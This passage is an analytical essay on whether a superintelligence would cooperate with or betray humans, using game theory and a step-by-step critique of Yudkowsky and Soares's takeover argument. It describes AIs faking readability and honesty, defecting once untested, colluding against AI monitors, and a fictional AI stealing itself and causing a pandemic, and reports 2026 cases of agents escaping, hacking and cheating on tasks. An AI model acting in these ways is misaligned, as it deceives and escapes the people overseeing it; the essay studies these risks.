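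People could make honesty more attractive by asking for less. If they ask for a share s of the universe, honesty is the AI's better option when (1 − s)h > f. For a share of 1%, they need to trust traitors only slightly less often than honest AIs. Soares considers a request for a single star system, and still expects the AI to refuse. He thinks a superintelligence could study how people made their decision and become almost certain that it hadn't depended on the AI's honesty. He compares the confidence this requires to the evidence from about 75 coin tosses, or a chance of error of about one in 4 × 10^22. Such confidence is plausible if the AI can observe that people never looked at the relevant part of its mind, but much less so if they looked in the right place and the AI has to estimate how much they understood.

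### Partial reading in experiments

Duclaux and colleagues tested what happens when programs can only partly identify their opponents. They used eight programs, including a version of FairBot. Mutual cooperation paid each program 2 and mutual defection paid 0. If only one defected, it got 3 and the other got −1. Each program cooperated if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with.

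In the main version of the experiment, cooperation appeared suddenly. When programs required 80% confidence and the available information removed 47% of the uncertainty about who the opponent was, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared, and every simulated population reached it. When the programs required only 50% confidence, removing 14% of the uncertainty was enough, or 7% if the information came from comparing source code. Programs that required certainty cooperated only when they could identify their opponents exactly. The thresholds depend on the choice of programs and on assumptions about some proofs that nobody has settled.

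In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) found a similar threshold in a model where players gradually adjust the numbers that determine their behaviour. If each player's behaviour depends strongly enough on the other's numbers, selfish learning leads towards cooperation instead of defection.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well language models read strategies. The models were given the code of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time, and 84.2% after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. A much smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, was right 75.1% of the time when it reasoned step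 by step, and 65.6% after the same change.

Some of these figures are above 2/3 and some are below, but they are not estimates of p. People wrote the programs for a public library and had no reason to deceive a language model. A superintelligence that wanted to look honest would be much harder to read.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Copies told to deceive their opponents when this would help didn't do much better than those opponents. When the researchers simulated competition between types of player in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both cooperative and deceptive populations were stable. In a coin-collecting game, players told only to maximize their own score took over. The programs relied less on reading each other's code after the first round, probably because they could respond to their opponent's past behaviour,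 so these results are weaker evidence about a one-shot game. The copies were also equally capable, so the experiment didn't test a cognitive gap.

Reading each other better may also help AIs cooperate against people. Developers sometimes use one AI to check another, and Duclaux and colleagues worry that AIs able to read each other could collude. They cite reports on a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which some AI agents ended their own runs to get information for others. This is the situation Yudkowsky describes, in which AIs understand each other better than people understand them.

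### Making an AI readable

If p is below 2/3, an AI that would gain from cooperating has a reason to make itself easier to read. A more capable AI might be better at this. It could redesign itself to be simpler, or explain its reasoning in steps that people can follow.

Soares accepts this, but argues that the AI has an even stronger incentive to appear readable while planning to betray people. For example, it could hide the password "potato" in an obscure part of its mind. People would understand most of its mind and decide to trust the AI. The AI would then cooperate with alien superintelligences that could find the password, but it would betray people because they couldn't.

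The condition h > 2f requires evidence that is much harder for a traitor to produce than for an honest AI. Tests often fail to provide it. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can change their behaviour without changing what the other observes, programs can achieve only the equilibria of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. An AI that can tell when people are testing it can behave well in every test and defect afterwards.

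People may not need to read an AI's whole mind, though. Suppose an AI offers to supply a city with electricity in return for land. It could have the power station controlled by a short program that people can check line by line, much as the verifier in an interactive proof runs only checks within its computing power. The city's residents would then have to trust the program and whatever stops the AI from replacing it, but not the AI's intentions.

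Soares objects to proposals for trade on the grounds that people who could verify that an AI would keep a complicated bargain could more easily build an AI that helps them unconditionally. This objection is good if the bargain concerns half the universe and people have to predict what the AI will do in the distant future. It is weaker against the electricity deal, which requires people to understand one short program and a lock. But a superintelligence might be able to break the lock, and few of the things people want from it would fit into a short program.

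### When greater ability hurts

In a variant of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor", the agent is more capable than the predictor and can simulate it exactly, so the agent can work out what is in the closed box. Whatever it finds, it gets an extra $1,000 by taking both boxes. The predictor can reason about the agent only in general terms, but that is enough to foresee this choice, so it leaves the closed box empty and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that couldn't simulate the predictor might have taken only the closed box and received $1 million.

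The same thing can happen in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An AI that predicts a person's choice and then picks its best response will defect whatever it predicts. If the person realises this, they will defect too, and both will get 1. To get 3, the AI has to adopt the honest policy before it considers its prediction, and then keep to it. The threshold example assumes that it can. The person also has to be able to tell that the AI has done this, which is part of what p measures.

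Early commitment can cause a different problem, which Daniel Kokotajlo described in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). Suppose two agents have to divide ten planets. Each can commit to demanding nine or be willing to share. If both are willing to share, they get five each. If only one demands nine, it gets nine and the other gets one. If both demand nine, they fight and get nothing.

If an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will demand nine, its expected results are

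demand: 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.5

share: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3

Two agents who think this way will both demand nine, and they will fight. DiGiovanni points out that very capable agents can therefore end up in conflicts that leave both worse off, because each agent's best choice given what it knew beforehand may turn out badly.

An agent that spends longer thinking may also find that the other has already made an irreversible commitment to demand nine planets. Its best response is then to accept the one that is left. A simple program that always demands nine could therefore do better against a brilliant predictor than another brilliant predictor would. The smarter agent can protect itself with a policy of refusing such demands. Soares expects a superintelligence to have this policy, because otherwise other agents would have a reason to remove parts of their own minds to make their threats convincing.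 But refusing leads to a fight if the simple program has already committed itself.

### Cooperation without reading the other mind

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Oesterheld argues that agents who will never meet or read each other may still have reason to cooperate. If the universe is large enough, it contains many agents who reason in similar ways but have different values. When one of them decides to help the others, that is evidence that the others will too.

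For example, suppose each agent has one planet. It can use the planet for a project worth 1 by its own values, or for a project worth 0.7 by its own values and 0.7 by those of a distant agent. If both choose the shared project, each gets 1.4 instead of 1. If choosing the shared project raises the probability that the other agent does the same by c, it pays when

0.7 + 0.7c > 1

or when c is above 3/7, about 43%. Causal decision theory gives no reason to choose the shared project, because neither agent can affect the other.

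A superintelligence's decisions probably correlate much more closely with those of other superintelligences than with ours. But if some of those other superintelligences care about people like us, it might spare us for their sake, and the gap between us and it would then matter much less. This hope depends on such agents existing, and on sparing us being a good use of what they offer. Soares doubts that it would be, because friendly agents elsewhere could use fewer resources to create flourishing civilisations in places where no hostile AI is in control.

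David Matolcsi makes a more concrete proposal in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). He suggests that if people build an aligned superintelligence, they should use some of their resources to run realistic simulations of societies that are about to build AI. When an AI takes over in a simulation, they observe whether it commits itself to leaving people unharmed. They give it ten real planets if it makes this commitment before it is capable enough to find out whether its world is real. An AI that takes over in the real world therefore has to consider that it may be in one of these simulations.

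If the AI spares Earth, it loses one planet in a real world and gains ten in a simulation that rewards the choice. If the probability that it is in such a simulation is s, it gains more than it loses on average when 10s > 1 − s, or when s is above 1/11. An AI with modest goals, such as its own survival, might spare Earth at a much lower probability, because one extra planet would be worth little to it.

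Soares objects that simulators might reward AIs for something quite different, such as filling the universe with corkscrews. Matolcsi replies that humanity's successful descendants would have more reason than most to simulate Earth at this moment. Soares also objects that the successful descendants might be too few to pay enough. Let r be the probability that people succeed in aligning AI, and T the total number of planets they would pay if they did. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible across all these outcomes will give up one planet only if

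rT > 1 − r

They have to give up more than 9 planets when r is 10%, and more than 99 when it is 1%. If success required 75 lucky coin tosses, as Soares suggests it might, they would have to give up about 4 × 10^22 planets. Matolcsi thinks the probability is far higher than that.

Matolcsi's proposal avoids the main problem with trading, because people don't have to check the AI that takes over their world. Their descendants do that, with the help of their own superintelligence. But the proposal depends on the AI binding itself while it can take over the world but can't yet tell whether that world is a simulation. It would fail if an AI passed through that stage very quickly or could already tell.

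### Having nothing to offer

A superintelligence might refuse to cooperate even if people could read it perfectly. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people will have no way to punish a superintelligence for breaking its word. In the story of the locked box, Soares expects the AI to manipulate whoever has the key, in which case it wouldn't need to offer them anything.

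We can represent this by changing one number in the threshold example. Suppose that when the person refuses to cooperate, the AI can take what it wants by force and gets 4 instead of 1. Its expected payoffs are now

honesty: 3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − p

pretence: 4p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − p

Pretence is better for the AI by 1 at every value of p. Even when the person reads the AI perfectly, the AI prefers 4 by force to 3 by agreement.

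To tell which problem we face, we can ask whether the AI would cooperate if people could read it perfectly. If it would, the obstacle is that they can't read it, and better ways to inspect AI would help. If it would still refuse, they need something it can't simply take, such as control over its electricity supply or a credible promise of future payment.

A cognitive gap can cause either problem, but one side can have nothing to offer even without a gap. An army that can seize a farm has little reason to buy the harvest, even if the farmer is cleverer than the general and knows exactly what the general is thinking. What people have to offer an AI may also change over time. While the AI still depends on them for chips and electricity, an agreement could benefit both sides. Once it can supply these itself, people may have lost their best chance to bargain, however well they understand it.

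## Testing for selective use, with one argument assessed in full

The claim that a superintelligence won't keep a bargain with people is a prediction based on a theory, for instance that the AI will choose whatever gets it the most of what it wants. Someone who makes this claim can't fairly dismiss a theory that predicts cooperation by saying that no human theory can describe a mind so far above ours, because their own theory is human too.

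The most common error in arguments from a cognitive gap is to use the gap to dismiss an opponent's framework while relying on one's own. For example, a pessimist might reject every argument that a superintelligence will be safe, on the grounds that it will find options the argument left out, and still conclude that it will kill everyone. But it might also find options the pessimist left out, such as a way to get everything it wants without harming anyone. If no human theory describes a superintelligence, predictions of catastrophe fail along with predictions of safety.

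Optimists can make the same mistake. *Resources for Chapter 5*, from the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, mentions the hope that sufficiently intelligent AIs will discover that it is right to help people flourish. An optimist might defend this hope by saying that only a limited human mind would think intelligence and kindness are separate. But the idea that they go together also came from human minds, so the same objection applies to it.

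Sceptics also make a prediction when they say there is no reason to change course because nobody can know what a superintelligence would do. They assume it is safe to carry on. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2025) describes people who reject forecasts of AI catastrophe because they lack a precise mathematical model, and then worry that AI will erode social trust, though they have no such model for that either. Others cite a mathematical result that supposedly rules out true intelligence, but can't explain why it doesn't rule out human intelligence.

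To test for selective use, we can state the reason for rejecting the opponent's framework as a general rule and then apply the rule to our own. The rule "No theory that humans invented will apply" rules out every framework, including ours. If the rule is "A theory that assumes the AI can't rewrite its own code will fail for an AI that can", our framework survives unless it makes the same assumption. To argue fairly from a cognitive gap, we therefore have to identify something in the opponent's framework that greater ability would break.

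### Why ignorance supplies no probabilities

Someone who decides that every theory fails may conclude that humans have an even chance of surviving, because either they survive or they do not. This reasoning uses the principle of indifference, which gives all possibilities the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them.

If we treat every outcome as equally likely, the probability of extinction depends on how we list the outcomes. Humans might flourish, live much as they do now, survive with no say in their future, or die out. With this list, the probability of extinction is one quarter. If we instead list one way to survive and three ways to die out (a war, a plague, and factories covering all the farmland), it is three quarters, even though we have learned nothing more about AI.

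A more careful list won't solve the problem. Suppose all we know about a van is that it has 60 kilometres to drive and will take between one and two hours. If every time is equally likely, the chance that it takes less than an hour and a half is 1/2. But we also know that its average speed will be between 30 and 60 kilometres an hour, and that it will take less than an hour and a half if the speed is above 40. If every speed is equally likely, the chance is

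(60 − 40) / (60 − 30) = 2/3

Indifference can also make a danger look very unlikely. If an argument for catastrophe has six steps, and a sceptic gives each a probability of one half for lack of anything better, the whole argument gets a probability of 1/64. Splitting every step into two, each also given one half, would reduce this to 1/4,096, although the argument is the same.

Equal probabilities are reasonable for a die because we know its faces are alike and a fair throw favours none of them. Nobody knows of such a symmetry among humanity's possible futures.

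### What to use instead

One alternative is a reference class, a group of similar cases whose results we know. *My thoughts on AI safety* points out that people can argue for unforeseen catastrophes from many technologies, including genetic engineering and even video games. No technology has killed everyone so far, which is some reason for optimism. But if 100 powerful technologies had each carried a 1% risk of doing so, humanity would have had a 37% chance (0.99^100) of surviving them all. People can also only look back on a record of survival, because if a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to look back.

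Alexander describes a less comforting reference class, the class of competitors. Humans replaced chimpanzees and other animals because humans were more intelligent, so a more intelligent AI might replace humans. AI is both a new technology and a possible competitor, so a forecaster must justify relying more on one class than the other.

Proved limits and physical laws, such as the speed of light, can set upper bounds on what an agent can do, even if we know nothing about its goals. Living things set lower bounds on what is possible, because anything they already do must be possible.

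Some predictions also hold across many goals. We can expect a friend to take a phone on holiday even if we don't know where they are going. Instrumental convergence applies similar reasoning to an AI's need for resources.

These methods often support only a range of probabilities. In a comment under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill describes the risk of an AI takeover as high but not extremely high, perhaps 1% to 40%. A wide range can still be enough for a decision. For example, a family that put the chance of a house fire anywhere between 1% and 40% should buy a smoke alarm.

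### The case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. The argument has six main steps:

1. Training an AI to succeed at difficult tasks will give it goals that it pursues on its own initiative.
2. Those goals will differ from what its makers intended.
3. An AI with such goals will prefer a world without us.
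4. It will be able to get the physical means to act against us.
5. It will win the conflict, by methods we can't foresee.
6. We will get only one chance, because we can't learn from a failure that kills everyone.

The book treats some things about a superintelligence as predictable. Its introduction, which Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, distinguishes hard calls from easy ones. Predicting which numbers someone will pick in a lottery, or which will come up, is hard, but predicting that the person will not win is easy. *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the book's online material, makes the same distinction for Stockfish, a leading chess engine whose moves, like Deep Blue's, are much harder to predict than its victory.

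So only the AI's methods are supposed to escape our theories, and the book can predict the result without contradicting itself. But predicting the result requires knowing the AI's goal, and that the AI is competent enough and can steer the domain. Stockfish's programmers gave it the goal of winning, and the rules of chess gave it a full set of pieces. For the AI, the first three steps of the argument have to establish the goal, and the fourth has to establish that it has the means to achieve it.

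### Would it win?

If we grant the other steps, the fifth needs only outcome prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the conflict to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army, as Kraus (2025) reports in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. The comparison illustrates how surprising and complete a defeat can be. But the modern army would win because of its weapons, not because its soldiers are cleverer, and an AI would first have to get the equivalent of those weapons.

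Intelligence may not be enough if the starting position is bad. *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* imagines a superintelligence playing chess with only its king and pawns against an ordinary player with a full set. The ordinary player wins easily, because the superintelligence has no brilliant move to find.

An AI might not have to start from such a position, because people may give it what it lacks. The book illustrates this with a story about an AI called Sable, which steals a copy of itself, hacks cryptocurrency to pay for computing power, and causes a pandemic of cancers. People then give it enormous computing resources to look for cures. Alexander finds the plot needlessly dramatic. In the early 2000s, people argued that nobody would be foolish enough to connect a dangerous AI to the internet or let it run a factory, and Alexander thinks companies will now compete to do such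 things.

Kraus instead takes the story to show that people could strengthen each obstacle Sable overcomes, for example by securing laboratories better or by using cheaper AIs to monitor a more capable one. By the time anyone builds a superintelligence, there could also be billions of other capable AI agents, some of which might help to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people won't know how to keep those agents on their side, and that the AIs could cooperate with each other against us. If that reply is right, the forecast of who will win also depends on the other AIs' goals.

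*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes how groups of AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and hacked other companies during the summer of 2026, coordinating to acquire resources and cheat on their tasks. This is good evidence that AIs can escape and cooperate in ways their makers didn't intend. It is weaker evidence that they would win a conflict, since several of these groups began and ended that summer.

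### How far the physical world can be steered

Sable eventually covers the Earth with power plants and invents microscopic factories that copy themselves. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page of the book's online material, points out that such factories already exist. Algae run on sunlight, are about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and can double their numbers in less than a day. Physics therefore doesn't rule out microscopic factories that copy themselves.

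Physics doesn't show how soon an AI could build something better. The same page praises the physicist Richard Feynman, who calculated in 1959 that all the information in the world's books could fit into a speck of dust. More than sixty years later, a memory card holds about a fifty-seventh as much, in a larger space. Physics was a good guide to what engineers could eventually approach, but not to how long it would take.

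Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection about slow experiments in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, arguing that a fast thinker would keep finding ways around the delays. Their example is the Human Genome Project, which produced most of its map in its last two years, using better methods, and finished two years ahead of its expected 15. That is an overall speed-up of only about 15%. A superintelligence might do far better, but we can't tell from this example how much better.

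The argument could still hold without microscopic factories, because an AI might instead use human helpers, existing robots or a natural virus. Human defences against these are mostly engineering, and people have been confidently wrong before about what could never be built. That is a reason not to trust the defences completely, but not a reason to expect them all to fail.

### From strange goals to hostile ones

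The book uses "want" in a modest sense. Stockfish wants to win in that it protects its queen and exploits its opponent's mistakes, but it never tries to stop anyone from switching it off. Grace warns that "goal-directedness" is a vague concept, and that the kind favoured by training or economic pressure may not be the kind that makes an AI dangerous. The first step requires an AI that pursues its goals well beyond its assigned task. The agents at OpenAI did this to some extent, which makes the step more plausible than it was when the book came out.

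In the second step, Yudkowsky and Soares make two claims that seem contradictory. They say that nobody can predict an AI's preferences, yet they are almost certain that those preferences will not match ours. *IABIED Book Review* explains the reasoning by comparing it to a lottery, in which nobody can predict the winning numbers but any given ticket will almost certainly lose. Human values occupy a tiny part of the space of possible goals, so on this reasoning an AI whose goals we can't choose will almost certainly not share our values.

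This step of the argument assumes indifference, meaning that every possible goal is equally likely. If a lottery draws six numbers from 49, a ticket has one chance in 13,983,816 of winning because the machine makes every combination equally likely. But training doesn't draw goals at random. Almost no random string of a hundred letters is an English sentence, yet a language model trained on English writes sentences nearly every time. We can infer little from the size of the target unless we also know how the training works.

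Training can still produce the wrong goal. *IABIED Book Review* describes a 2022 experiment in which an AI learned a computer game where it had to collect a coin that was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the AI kept going to the end and rarely collected it. During training, "go to the coin", "go to the end", "go to a yellow thing" and "go to a round thing" had all worked equally well. Which one the AI learns depends on what the training method favours, for example whether it tends to find the simplest goal, so we can't assume that all four are equally likely.

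Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on evolution. It selected humans for having descendants, but humans ended up liking ice cream and using contraception. Kraus objects that no engineer paused evolution to test the results and make changes. Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), adds that today's AIs learn from human writing, and that when they misbehave, their motives are usually familiar. For example, chatbots flatter people because flattery keeps people talking. These objections make it doubtful that an AI's goals will be completely alien, but they don't show that its goals will be good.

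The third step requires more than strange goals. According to Peter Wildeford's summary, reproduced in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a superintelligence would see people both as competitors for resources and as a threat that could switch it off. It would then have a reason to remove them whatever its goals were, with few exceptions. But a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that a sufficiently advanced AI could make itself safe from people with less than a trillionth of its resources. If sparing us takes so few resources, a very slight preference for or against our survival would determine whether it did. An AI could miss human values by a wide margin and still slightly prefer to leave people alive. So even if the lottery argument worked, it would not make extinction nearly as certain as misalignment.

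### One chance, and whether people can check

Collier thinks the final step depends on AI becoming superhuman very suddenly, which the book barely defends. If progress is gradual, people can learn from their failures with weaker systems. *Contra Collier on IABIED* replies with the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. Engineers already know a lot about spacecraft, which would help, but they would still have only one chance to deflect it. The essay adds that Sable can't improve itself much until people have lost control, so the story doesn't need a sudden leap to superintelligence.

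The reply is right that a gradual approach doesn't give us a second chance with the first AI that can defeat us, but having only one chance doesn't make failure likely. A first parachute jump also allows no second attempt, and most people survive it because engineers tested the parachute with dummies. The disagreement is about whether testing weaker AIs is a good way to learn how that first dangerous AI will behave. Yudkowsky and Soares think it isn't, because an AI that couldn't take over has no reason to try, and may behave quite differently once it can. Kraus doubts that there will be such a sharp divide between AIs that are safe to study and AIs that are too powerful to stop.

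The weaker party's ability to check matters here too. People who can't verify an AI's intentions might hope to have AIs solve the alignment problem and then check the solution. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people "simply can't tell" which proposed solutions are right. That is too sweeping, since people can check a formal proof about a program however clever its author was. Their claim may still hold for the central question of what the AI will do once it has power, because nobody knows how to state that as a theorem.

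Kraus also finds it implausible that the world would ignore as many warnings as it does in the story. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, yet its makers do no real safety testing. Real companies test their models far more. But testing doesn't help much if people are slow to act on what they find, and Yudkowsky and colleagues write that OpenAI's agents first got loose in May and that the company didn't disclose this even partly until the end of July.

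MacAskill asks how Yudkowsky and Soares can be so confident that all present safety work will be insufficient. Someone replied that the real question is how anyone can be confident that it will be sufficient. Neither question establishes a probability. If we don't know whether the work will be enough, we are not justified in assuming either answer.

### Does the argument defeat itself?

Collier accuses the book of being "selectively permeable to evidence". The book argues that AIs will have alien goals because engineers grow them by training instead of designing them by hand. But Collier writes that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006 while assuming that people would design AIs by hand. The two arguments are consistent, since different premises can support the same conclusion. But if we would expect alien goals just as strongly either way, learning that engineers grow AIs shouldn't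 make us more confident that AIs will have them.

The book could also be applying its argument selectively if it dismisses experiments on today's AIs because a superintelligence will be so different, while relying on evolution and chess engines, which are at least as different from a superintelligence. The book's reason for the distinction is that good behaviour from an AI too weak to take over might disappear once it becomes strong enough, whereas the lesson from evolution is about how training shapes goals at any level of ability. This is a fair reason to distrust tests of behaviour, but not to dismiss experiments on how training shapes goals, which are more direct evidence than the evolution of apes.

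The argument therefore doesn't defeat itself, but its conclusion is much more confident than its steps allow. Alexander estimates that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, puts the chance of extinction at 95% to 99%. Someone who gives each of the six steps a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument

0.9^6 ≈ 53%

To reach 95%, the steps would need to average more than 99% each. Extinction could also happen in other ways, so the total risk may be higher than the argument's probability. In the discussion with MacAskill, a critic, Buck, says that much weaker claims would justify most of what the authors want people to do, and that the book emphasises a stronger claim that it fails to justify.

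| Step | Kind of claim | Support | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI pursues its own goals | Goals | Companies train agents to complete long tasks, and some agents have exceeded their instructions | Capable agents that reliably keep to their tasks |
| Its goals are not the intended ones | Goals | The coin experiment and the analogy with evolution | Training that produces the intended goals even in new situations |
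| It prefers a world without us | Goals | People use resources and could switch it off | A slight preference for sparing us, or a lasting need for us |
| It gets the physical means | Steering the physical world | Algae show what is possible, and people give AIs access to equipment | Defences that hold, or delays long enough for people to react |
| It wins by unforeseen methods | Outcome prediction | Stronger players win with moves that weaker players can't predict | Too large a handicap, or equally capable AIs on our side |
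| We get only one chance | What tests of weaker AIs can reveal | An AI may behave differently once it can take over | Methods that work on weaker AIs and provably or reliably carry over |
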